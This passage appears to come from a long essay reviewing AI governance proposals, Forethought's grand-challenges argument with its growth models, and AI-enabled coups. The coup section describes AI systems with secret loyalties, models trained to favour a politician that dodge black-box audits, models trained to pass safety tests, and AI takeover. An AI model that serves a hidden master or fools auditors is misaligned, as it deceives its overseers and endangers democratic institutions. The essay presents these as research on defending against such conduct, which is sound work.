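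A fixed wait would matter more as AI research got faster. In the toy model's r = 2 case, a 90-day wait barely changes the pace during the first doubling of software but could roughly halve it by the fifth. The wait would also set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment. Amodei opposes a general pause. His waits would repeat with every much stronger model, but even ten would add only about two and a half years.

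David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. The concern is fair for expensive tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models.

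Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest of these proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would have to act |
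|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for 20 years, and abilities that could lead to it | National governments, then an international body |
| Plan A | Intelligence explosions, secret research and AI above a rising limit | The US and China, then other countries |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible | The US government, working with others |
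| Amodei's proposals | Risky training runs, and the speed at which AI helps build its successor | US lawmakers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, precursor systems and advanced development | US lawmakers |

The bill has the same difficulty with definitions as ControlAI's plan. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill's list of precursors would outlaw today's AI. That month Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is close to the part of Plan A that Kokotajlo considers most important, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the work of building better AI an AI may do before the ban applies.

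## Forethought's grand challenges and the claim that alignment is not enough

Under both MIRI's Halt and Plan A, governments would let developers build superintelligence once researchers had solved alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the future could still go badly wrong after that. In the paper that set much of Forethought's agenda, they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would produce about a century of technological progress in a decade.

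To show what that speed would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The US would bomb Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. But people wouldn't think any faster, and many institutions would keep their timetables. In 2020 a US advisory committee met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice. During a tenfold acceleration, the world would change as much in that month as it now does in ten months.

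### From AI researchers to a century in a decade

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper's calculations use 4%. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work, grows much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow about 25 times as much AI work each year as the year before.

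MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is about 80, since AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. Either way, once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, AI will determine how fast the total grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this parity within two decades and think it could come well within one. The century in a decade would begin soon after parity.

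They offer two scenarios for the ten years after parity:

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Chips for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The paper's text at one point gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but its own table supports only ten million.

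The next step is to work out how much research effort a century of progress would take. The paper borrows a formula from growth economics, in which S is research effort and A is the level of technology:

**Growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 / A^2.4**

The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that 100 times the effort speeds up research only about 30-fold. Dividing by A^2.4 allows for new ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at 4% × 0.75 / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Making it grow ten times faster for a decade takes the following:

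1. Effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up as ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which makes it 29 times larger after ten years.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 620-fold.

If effort rises smoothly with no initial jump, it has to double every year, growing about 1,000-fold over ten years. The conservative scenario provides 10,000 times that.

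### The limits of thinking

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore model research effort, S, as a combination of thinking, C, and physical inputs, P, with S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to increase by 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000-fold, to raise S 620-fold, and this is the figure they adopt. A smooth rise would need a few times more, but still far less than ten million. Putting the conservative scenario into the formula with physical inputs frozen gives more than 150 years of progress in the decade, compared with the 300 or more that they find without physical limits.

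However, this way of combining the two inputs assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. That is doubtful for a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. The paper replies that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance rapidly while particle physics made little progress. AI could also design much better experiments and get more out of existing data.

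This makes a fast decade more plausible but changes which problems it would bring. A century of progress mostly in mathematics and software would advance hacking and persuasion much more than asteroid mining. For the physical challenges, the paper relies partly on an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. In one of its examples, a $100,000 robot works five times the hours of a $50,000-a-year employee. It earns $225,000 a year after $25,000 in running costs, so it pays for itself in under six months. The example assumes that the robot can do the whole job, which would require further progress.

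### The weakest step

The argument doesn't depend on a software feedback loop, because the conservative scenario leaves it out. A reader who thinks r is below 1 can therefore still accept most of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would make progress accelerate. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he expects massive acceleration but a more muted software-only explosion than some others predict.

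But the conservative scenario requires algorithms to become 10,000 times more efficient while the largest training runs stop growing. Elsewhere the paper links the two, projecting a 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency alongside a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. If algorithms stopped improving when training runs stopped growing, only the 1,000-fold growth in chips would remain. That would be just enough, and only if experiments were never a constraint.

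The weakest step in the paper's argument is the formula that relates research effort to technological progress. Economists fitted it to data from about 1930 to 2020, when the effective number of researchers grew roughly 20-fold. The paper applies it to a ten-million-fold increase, and nobody knows whether the same exponents hold for an increase that large.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic rule, under which each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, but only by the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6%, which gives roughly 70 years of progress instead of 100. The footnote also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this rule the case "no longer seems clear". *AI Governance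 Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys critics who raise similar doubts about the growth assumptions and about shortages of compute, physical inputs and knowledge.

Forethought's agenda could still be justified if the figure were much lower, though. Forty years of progress in a decade would be four times the normal pace, and few parliaments or treaty bodies can work four times faster. The agenda loses most of its urgency only if AI's effect on research turns out to be small or builds up over several decades.

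### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They measure this on a scale that runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. If a permanent dictatorship would destroy half of the value on that scale, a decision that changed its chance by 0.2 percentage points would just reach the threshold.

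This definition is broader than that of an existential risk. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would leave most of humanity's prospects intact, but preventing the seizure could still be a grand challenge. The definition also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades.

The paper lists AI takeover first, followed by highly destructive technologies, concentration of power (including AI-enabled coups), value lock-in, AI agents and digital minds, the governance of space, competitive pressure to cut corners, and damage to society's ability to reason. It also includes "unknown unknowns" and abundance, since people could waste the chance to make everyone much richer.

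Nobody can measure 0.1% of the value of the future, so the threshold is a rough filter. Many challenges pass it, and it doesn't rank them, so one that matters 300 times as much as another gets the same label. The list is good evidence that alignment isn't the only thing that matters, but a researcher can't use it to decide how to divide her time between alignment and everything else.

### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

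MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, in some cases, the objection that challenges other than alignment don't need attention yet. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other challenges irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them better than anyone could today. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value now.

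How far alignment falls short depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its operators want would help an operator who wanted to become a dictator. An AI that acted for everyone's benefit might solve far more of the grand challenges, but someone would have to choose to build it, and people with power would have to let it act.

Some challenges would also arrive before superintelligence could help. The paper argues that a human takeover could come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI that assists people who already have money, troops or political office needs less ability than AI acting alone. After taking over, those people would control the later superintelligence and could decline to ask it how to restore democracy. Engineered pandemics and AI that misleads the public could also come too early for superintelligence to help.

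Some challenges may be best dealt with long before they arrive, because the opportunities to do so close. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by about 2027, and these could last for decades, as the last major space treaty has changed little in nearly 60 years. Other opportunities close when people lose leverage. Machine learning researchers could refuse as a group to work for reckless companies, but the threat will have little force once AI can do their jobs. Political terms last for years, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in office when it ends.

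People may also fail to notice that an intelligence explosion has begun, because each step looks modest. The paper suggests agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. This would be useful even to someone who doubted that a century of progress would happen in a decade, because the agreement would impose little burden if the trigger never came.

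The last reply is that even if AI will do much of the work, people can make its help more useful and get it sooner. Collecting data and defining questions in advance could bring that help forward by months, which might be enough for a solution to arrive before the problem. Governments could change the rules that keep civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the strongest models. Developers could train AI advisers to challenge politicians instead of flattering them. Wide access to those advisers would make it harder for a small group to keep the advantage for itself. Supporters of delay would find this reply hard to reject, because their plan to rely on superintelligence fails if nobody can use it or will listen to it.

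### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. The US and China could agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has superintelligence, it will have little reason to make that agreement. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made a similar argument about sharing wealth in 2018.

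Suppose both countries put China's chance of winning at 20%. China can race for a 20% chance of controlling everything, or accept a guaranteed 20% share. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the guaranteed share is worth more, but that depends on China's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral country values twice the share twice as much. A risk-averse country values each additional increase in its share less than the last, and a simple way to model this is to value a share at its square root.

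| China's attitude | Value of a sure 20% | Value of a 20% chance of everything | Smallest sure share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Risk-averse (square root) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4% |

A risk-neutral China is indifferent between the two. If the US is also risk-neutral, it will insist on 80%, so neither side gains from a deal and even a slight loss from negotiating would rule one out. If both are risk-averse, the US would accept anything above 64% (the square of 0.8) and China anything above 4%. That leaves 32% of the future to bargain over, so a deal can benefit both sides.

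Most people are more cautious than the square root implies. The US cost-benefit guidelines that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite use a risk aversion of 1.4, while the square root corresponds to 0.5. But governments competing for power may be less cautious than households, because a leader who mainly wants to dominate the rival gets little from a guaranteed minority share, however rich it makes the country.

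The bargain also depends on both sides having similar views of the odds. If each government believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. A very close race, in which each side overrates itself, could therefore be harder to settle than one with an obvious leader.

Enforcement is the larger problem, as it was for Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits of an American project. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI might help, for example through automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty. But AI good enough to hold a superpower to a treaty may not exist until one side is already close to winning. The argument gives governments a good reason to start negotiating early, but no way to enforce an agreement.

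### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences, because they expect both to come late. They would still want a few people to become experts, in case these technologies affect other challenges. They also suggest postponing some events, for example by temporarily banning settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people have time to ask superintelligent advisers how to divide up the stars.

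Some of their colleagues would postpone much more. In *Which questions can't we punt*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author propose a "just-in-time" approach. They focus on the period before AI increases humanity's capacity for strategic research 100-fold, which they guess will last about five years but could last from one and a half to fifteen. Because work done now on later questions may add almost nothing to what AI will soon produce, they want researchers to assume that late-stage questions can wait unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

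| Subject | The 2025 paper | The just-in-time approach |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | Start now | Start on those that could happen soon; leave those that need much stronger AI |
| Space | Start now, because new rules may last | Leave it, apart from concepts, coalitions and some scoping |
| Digital minds | Research rights and design standards now | Ask now when the issue will arise and which decisions will stick; leave most of the detail |
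| Alignment of superintelligence | Start now | Leave much of it; study misalignment in earlier systems |

The disagreement is partly about how certain it is that AI help will arrive in time. A commenter in the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt* calculated that if there is a 50% chance that AI will later do 100 times as much work on a question, research on it today loses only about half its value, compared with about nine-tenths if the chance is 90%. Some questions matter more than twice as much as others, so a 50% chance shouldn't rule out working now on a late-stage question that is important enough.

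The same commenter thought it would be hard to be more than 90% sure, because a company might keep its best models to itself, or AI might become good at engineering long before it was good at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accepted the arithmetic but found such confidence easier to justify. They added that early research should aim at the cases where AI help doesn't come, and that nobody knows whether people today have more influence over those cases or the ones where it does. Another commenter noted that their argument applies to thinking, while disease monitoring and other physical defences can take years to build even with excellent planning.

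The just-in-time approach is more convincing for detailed plans than for precedents. Designing a legal code for superintelligent agents this year would achieve little, but if diplomats are negotiating a space treaty, advice has to reach them before they sign it. Forethought seems to want both kinds of work. Its *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (March 2026) says the group is working on space governance and on evaluating the character of AI systems, and is very interested in automating its own kind of strategic research.

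### The case for putting alignment first

The most serious criticism of the grand-challenges agenda is that one challenge, AI takeover, may outweigh all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse put it first on their list and agree that it has no widely accepted solution, but they leave it mostly to other writers. If takeover is by far the most likely result of building superintelligence, as MIRI's researchers believe, plans for space law and digital rights will almost certainly go unused.

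A simple model shows when this criticism succeeds. Let p be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, and q the chance that people ruin the future in some other way if it doesn't. The chance of a good outcome is (1 − p) × (1 − q). Suppose a research programme can cut either risk by ten percentage points, and q is 50%.

| Risk of AI takeover | Gain from cutting takeover risk | Gain from cutting the other risks |
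|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points | 9 points |

In this model, working on the larger risk is always better, so people who think takeover is 90% likely are right to put alignment first, while those who think it is 10% likely have good reason to look elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Nobody has a comparable survey for q, and the model's assumption that both risks are equally easy to reduce is a guess. The wider agenda's neglect counts in its favour, because the first few researchers on a subject usually achieve more than the next few on a crowded one.

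Doubts about what would follow alignment can also support a Halt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. The scientist Michael Nielsen recommended the book, but his main objection was that even a controlled, obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising at best and fatal at worst. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that this objection strengthens the case against building superintelligence, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to regard an obedient one as a problem they would love to have. Someone who accepts Forethought's whole list of challenges could reasonably conclude that humanity should wait until it is better prepared for all of them.

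MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest three ways to slow the explosion down without a moratorium. A leading country could build a large enough lead to go slowly, or governments could require safety tests that would be worth having anyway. Their third suggestion is to start the explosion earlier. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave fewer improvements for automated researchers to find later, so the fastest period would be less extreme. This might help if the main danger is that institutions can't keep up, but if it is misalignment, starting earlier would use up years that alignment researchers need.

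## AI-enabled coups

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could use AI to seize power before AI could do so by itself. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group might seize power by using AI in place of human supporters. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

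The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation. This would take AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Some versions of the argument also require robots that can replace soldiers.

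### Coordination and legitimacy

In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson accepts much of the objection that coups depend more on coordination and legitimacy than on force. He draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. In Singh's account, soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by announcing their victory on the radio. If nobody contradicts them, a tenth of an army can defeat a majority that opposes the coup, because those soldiers don't know how many others oppose it too.

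In stable democracies, soldiers expect their colleagues to defend the constitution, which protects against coups. Autonomous weapons might not provide this protection. Davidson says a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems secretly obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Training military AI to stay out of politics would therefore help anyone who controlled the few systems that didn't, because the rest would not resist.

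Legitimacy also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which military rulers handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate. But that would require AI and robots to run much of the economy. Until then, a general strike could cripple a government even if it had an obedient robot army, so the objection that a coup needs the public's cooperation should hold for longer than the objection that it needs soldiers' cooperation.

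### Loyalty and access

Of the three risk factors Forethought identifies, the most overt is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one leader. A president could argue that military robots should be under the commander-in-chief's control, as weapons always have been. Davidson thinks a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text would make it illegal. A war or the threat of one would make it easier to deploy the robots before anyone had settled the question.

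An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but covertly works for someone else. Company executives are in the best position to create one. Once AI systems do most AI research, a chief executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to its successors. If the military later bought systems descended from these, inspecting them at purchase might be years too late.

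The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a political strategy or break into military systems, even if the armed forces used no AI from their company. It would also help them hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker tools.

An AI-enabled coup does not require developers to have solved alignment. If a leader wrongly believes that an AI is loyal, the coup might succeed anyway, and the AI might then take power for itself. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that this danger might deter companies, because a company that can teach an AI to hide its loyalties has good reason to worry that the AI is hiding some from it. Davidson answered that a company already willing to sell the system widely must have decided it was safe enough. But he conceded that plotters would need to spread their AI through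 the military faster than competitors did, so a company that took misalignment seriously might hesitate.

### Three routes to power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Autonomous weapons might allow one person to stage a military coup by controlling enough of the force through the chain of command, a hidden loyalty or hacking.

Someone could also build a private force. This is normally slow and hard to hide, because it takes many workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a company that automates research and manufacturing, becomes enormously rich and switches its factories to making weapons when the government tries to break it up. This route needs the most new technology, including something close to the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

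The third route is the erosion of democracy from within, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader watch opponents, enforce laws selectively and replace officials who object. If taxes from AI companies could fund the government, it would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, a problem already familiar in countries that depend on oil revenue.

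Davidson told AXRP that the US has roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would require about two uncertain steps and, for the sake of argument, gave each a 40% chance, which yields 16%. He then said that a company and a president offer separate routes, so perhaps their chances should be added. If each route independently had a 16% chance, the total would be 29%. The estimate shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it is too rough for finer comparisons.

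A coup by a president looks more plausible than one by an AI company. A company would have to hide its AI's loyalty from employees and customers, and someone might discover it years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and one company's AI might not be able to control them all together. A president, by contrast, could openly demand loyal AI and claim to have the law on his side.

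### What a fast takeoff adds

A fast takeoff makes exclusive access to advanced AI much more dangerous, because a lead of a few months can then be worth years of ordinary progress. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, so they would have such a lead over the public by default. Automating research would also remove many of the employees who might notice what their leaders were doing.

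A competitor that trails by six months will match today's best systems in six months, however large the gap in capability. A lead is therefore decisive only if its owner can turn it into lasting power before rivals catch up. Hacking might take weeks, while building factories and an army could take years, so a fast software takeoff makes hacking much more worrying than a military buildup. Forethought adds that a leader could prolong its advantage by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

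Catching up in AI capability doesn't help much against AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president's opponents might have equally good systems, but they couldn't install them on robots that the government controls.

| Part of the argument | What a fast takeoff changes | What remains if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | Governments deploy it before deciding whom it should obey | Most of the risk, since a leader could replace soldiers and officials over many years |
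| Secret loyalties | Auditors fall behind the developer, and fewer people see the research | Tampering by insiders or foreign states, but auditors have time to improve |
| Exclusive access | A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability | Much less, unless a government or company gains a monopoly |
| A private force | Its owner might finish before anyone could react | Very little, because the authorities would probably notice |
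| Erosion of democracy | Courts and voters have less time to respond | Most of the risk, since this already happens without advanced AI |

These are judgements about the logic of each part, not measurements. They suggest that research on who commands military and government AI would be worth doing even without an intelligence explosion, while research on controlling a sudden monopoly depends much more on a fast takeoff.

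### Safeguards as research questions

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that would need to be in place before AI could seriously help coup plotters. Most aren't ready to use, and each raises a question that researchers would have to answer.

| Safeguard | Research question |
|---|---|
| Rules for lawful use | Whom should an AI obey when authorities disagree about the law? |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Can auditors find a loyalty without knowing whom it serves? |
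| Separation of powers within a project | Which approvals would stop a chief executive without stalling ordinary research? |
| Shared access | Who can have a dangerous capability without making misuse much more likely? |
| AI that refuses to help | Can it recognise a coup from the small part of the work it sees? |

**Rules for lawful use.** An AI told to follow the law still needs a way to decide what to do when a president and a court give opposite accounts of the law. It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, but that would give the writers too much power. It could defer to a committee or supreme court, but then that body could stage a coup. It could interpret the text itself, but then someone could exploit a loophole. The most promising option may be to have it predict what a court would decide if the judges were reasonable and acting in good faith, though nobody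 has defined this precisely.

Some harmful acts, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may be legal, so the rules would have to ban them separately. One tentative proposal is to forbid autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to handle any human insurrection.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI might enforce the law too well. The US began with an illegal rebellion. If California tried to secede illegally but with wide support, an automated army would already have been trained to react in a particular way, whereas human soldiers don't have to decide in advance. Davidson agreed that even a careful rule might make countries too rigid, and said he hadn't thought much about how often illegal acts have done good.

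**Separation of powers within a project.** A plotter who can see the safety tests can train a system to pass them. Companies could therefore keep the people who train a model apart from those who test it. They could also require several people to review code, and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can detect later changes. These measures have to work even against senior executives, who can normally demand any access they want.

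Researchers routinely alter models for good reasons, including to study hidden loyalties. They also test versions without the usual safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter asked why companies make such versions at all. The reply was that companies could perhaps make one only when a test required it and delete it afterwards.

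### More than one supplier

Davidson suggests that armed forces buy AI from at least two companies and use each company's systems to check the other's. For example, one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. How much this helps depends on whether a coup would need both companies' AI or only one's. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having a secret loyalty, the chance that both do is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, which is higher than with a single supplier.

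| Arrangement | Chance that a hidden loyalty could turn some of the force against the state | Chance that it could disable some of the force |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 5% |
| Two suppliers, each running half the robots | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| One supplier controls each robot, the other can stop it | 0.25% | 9.75% |

Splitting the army between two AI suppliers nearly doubles the chance that some of it is disloyal. This is still safer than using one supplier if the loyal half would fight back, but Singh's research suggests that most of an army often does nothing during a coup. Requiring both systems to agree before the army acts protects much better against a coup, but it also lets either supplier switch off the army in a war.

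The calculation also assumes that the suppliers are independent. If both used the same company's AI to write their software, a single hidden loyalty could affect both. Forethought therefore wants several AI projects involved in design as well as production, which would be impossible with a single national AGI project.

### Searching for hidden loyalties

Much of the follow-up research has concerned secret loyalties. Formation Research, a safety organisation, took up the subject partly because of the coup report, according to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*. For one of its projects, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally. They then tested auditing methods that rely only on talking to a model or examining its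 answers.

These audits failed when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. Knowing the politician's identity helped a little. Checking the training data worked better, but was less precise when harmful examples made up a smaller share of it. The results don't show how well auditors would do with access to a model's internal workings, but they support the coup report's call for auditors to see the training data and code, which a dishonest executive would have reason to withhold.

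Inspecting training data isn't enough to establish whether a model has a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that innocent-looking data can pass on hidden traits, and that an attacker could corrupt the systems meant to monitor a model. It sorts loyalties by how often they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. Existing experiments cover loyalties that activate rarely and leave the model little choice of action. A model that looked for opportunities in every conversation and devised its own methods would be far more useful to someone plotting a coup, but nobody yet knows whether current techniques could produce one.

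Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the situational awareness and independence for such sophisticated loyalties, though they may gain both soon. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the danger will be greatest when AI reaches expert level in AI research.

Defenders have one advantage. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, whereas an AI that is misaligned by accident could have almost any goal. Auditors can list the people and governments most likely to corrupt a model, then test whether the model treats them differently from similar ones. In July 2025, for example, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended.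 Testing whether the model treated Musk differently from other business leaders might have caught this before release. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) also concludes that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

This research could also help attackers. One participant in the discussion of the agenda suggested publishing studies of disloyal test models without explaining how the models were made. That would keep the most dangerous details secret but make the results harder for other researchers to check.

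### Policy and the models of 2026

Governments already use frontier models for military work, although these audits are not yet mature. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help choose military targets. People still command the forces, so this is far from a robot army, but it makes a hidden loyalty in a model more valuable.

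Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and they want private specialists to try to corrupt frontier models. They also propose voluntary security standards, a centre where companies and agencies could share warnings, and new government research programmes. They doubt that companies will pay for enough of this work themselves. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds that government agencies have policies for employees who might abuse their access, but haven't yet adapted them to AI systems with similar access. These proposals would help against spies and corrupt employees, but would help less against a president who openly demanded AI loyal to him, because the agencies that would do the checking report to him.

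**AI that refuses to help.** Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values it wants the models to have. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* (Belshaw) highlights the document's comparison between Claude and a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

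Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and automation would remove that check. The closest replacement so far is the rule that Claude should refuse to help seize power, even if Anthropic orders it. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, a kind of control no commander has over a soldier's conscience, so the rule is only as strong as the obstacles to changing the model. *Project Almira* asks who would enforce the rule if control of the company changed, and Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks how the document should be amended.

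Plotters could also divide the work into tasks that look harmless. For example, lobbying is legal, and finding a weakness in a computer system is the first step in repairing it. Forethought therefore recommends keeping records of AI sessions and reviewing them for patterns across many sessions, in addition to training models to refuse.

**Shared access.** Giving more people a powerful system makes a coup harder but may help terrorists and criminals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would make most strategic advice public, offer hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. Even a capability too dangerous to publish should never belong to just one person or group.

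In 2026, Anthropic followed something like the advice on hacking. It kept its Claude Mythos model from general release and gave organisations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access for defensive work. This let them start repairing weaknesses before similar models spread. But a private company chose who got access, and no public body had agreed the criteria. The arrangement reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders more clearly than it reduced the company's own power.

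### When fear of a coup becomes an excuse

Leaders who fear a coup may decide to take control of AI themselves. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that they might install allies to supervise AI companies, or race harder against foreign rivals. One reply was that any particular group is unlikely to win and its allies may betray it, so it would do better to help prevent coups by anyone. This is good advice for a group that doubts its chances, but it is less persuasive to a president who already commands the army. The safest measures are therefore those that would also bind the official who introduces them.

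Another commenter argued that a human dictatorship might be less bad than an AI takeover. If a dictatorship would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, a successful coup that ended the race could be an improvement whenever the risk of AI takeover was above 10%. But a plotter would have to trust AI with enormous power and couldn't ask many people to watch it, since most of them would oppose the coup. The attempt could therefore cause the AI takeover it was meant to prevent. An international race might also continue after a coup. Davidson has argued that rule by one person could be worse than AI takeover, which would undermine the calculation's starting assumption.

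Most of these safeguards assume a democracy with courts, rival parties and companies that can refuse a contract. Davidson told AXRP that he sometimes finds the problem almost hopeless in China and Russia, where leaders have already removed many of the checks that an AI-enabled coup would have to overcome. Democracies could refuse to sell their best AI to such governments, but he expects that this would only delay the problem until China can supply its own. A ruler who no longer needed soldiers or officials might then stay in power indefinitely.

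## AI tools for public reasoning and for governance research itself

Voters, judges and officials can stop an AI-enabled coup only if they understand what is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse count "epistemic disruption", meaning damage to a society's ability to reason, among their grand challenges. But they also think AI could help people reason better together, and they want work on tools for this to start before an intelligence explosion.

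### What could go wrong

The most familiar fear is mass persuasion. A government or company could use AI to hold a private conversation with every voter at once, which no campaign could afford to do with human staff. Blanket distrust is almost the opposite problem. People who learn that AI can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments altogether, which would make them hard to manipulate but also hard to warn about a real danger.

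AI could also produce viral ideologies if someone used it to generate many versions of a doctrine and spread whichever one held its followers best. People might also ignore important discoveries because they sound absurd. If quantum theory and the spread of both universal human rights and fascism had all come within ten years, people would have had much less time to work out which ideas deserved their support. Ignored discoveries are mainly a problem when progress is very fast, but mass persuasion needs only good chatbots and is also the easiest of the four to study in an experiment.

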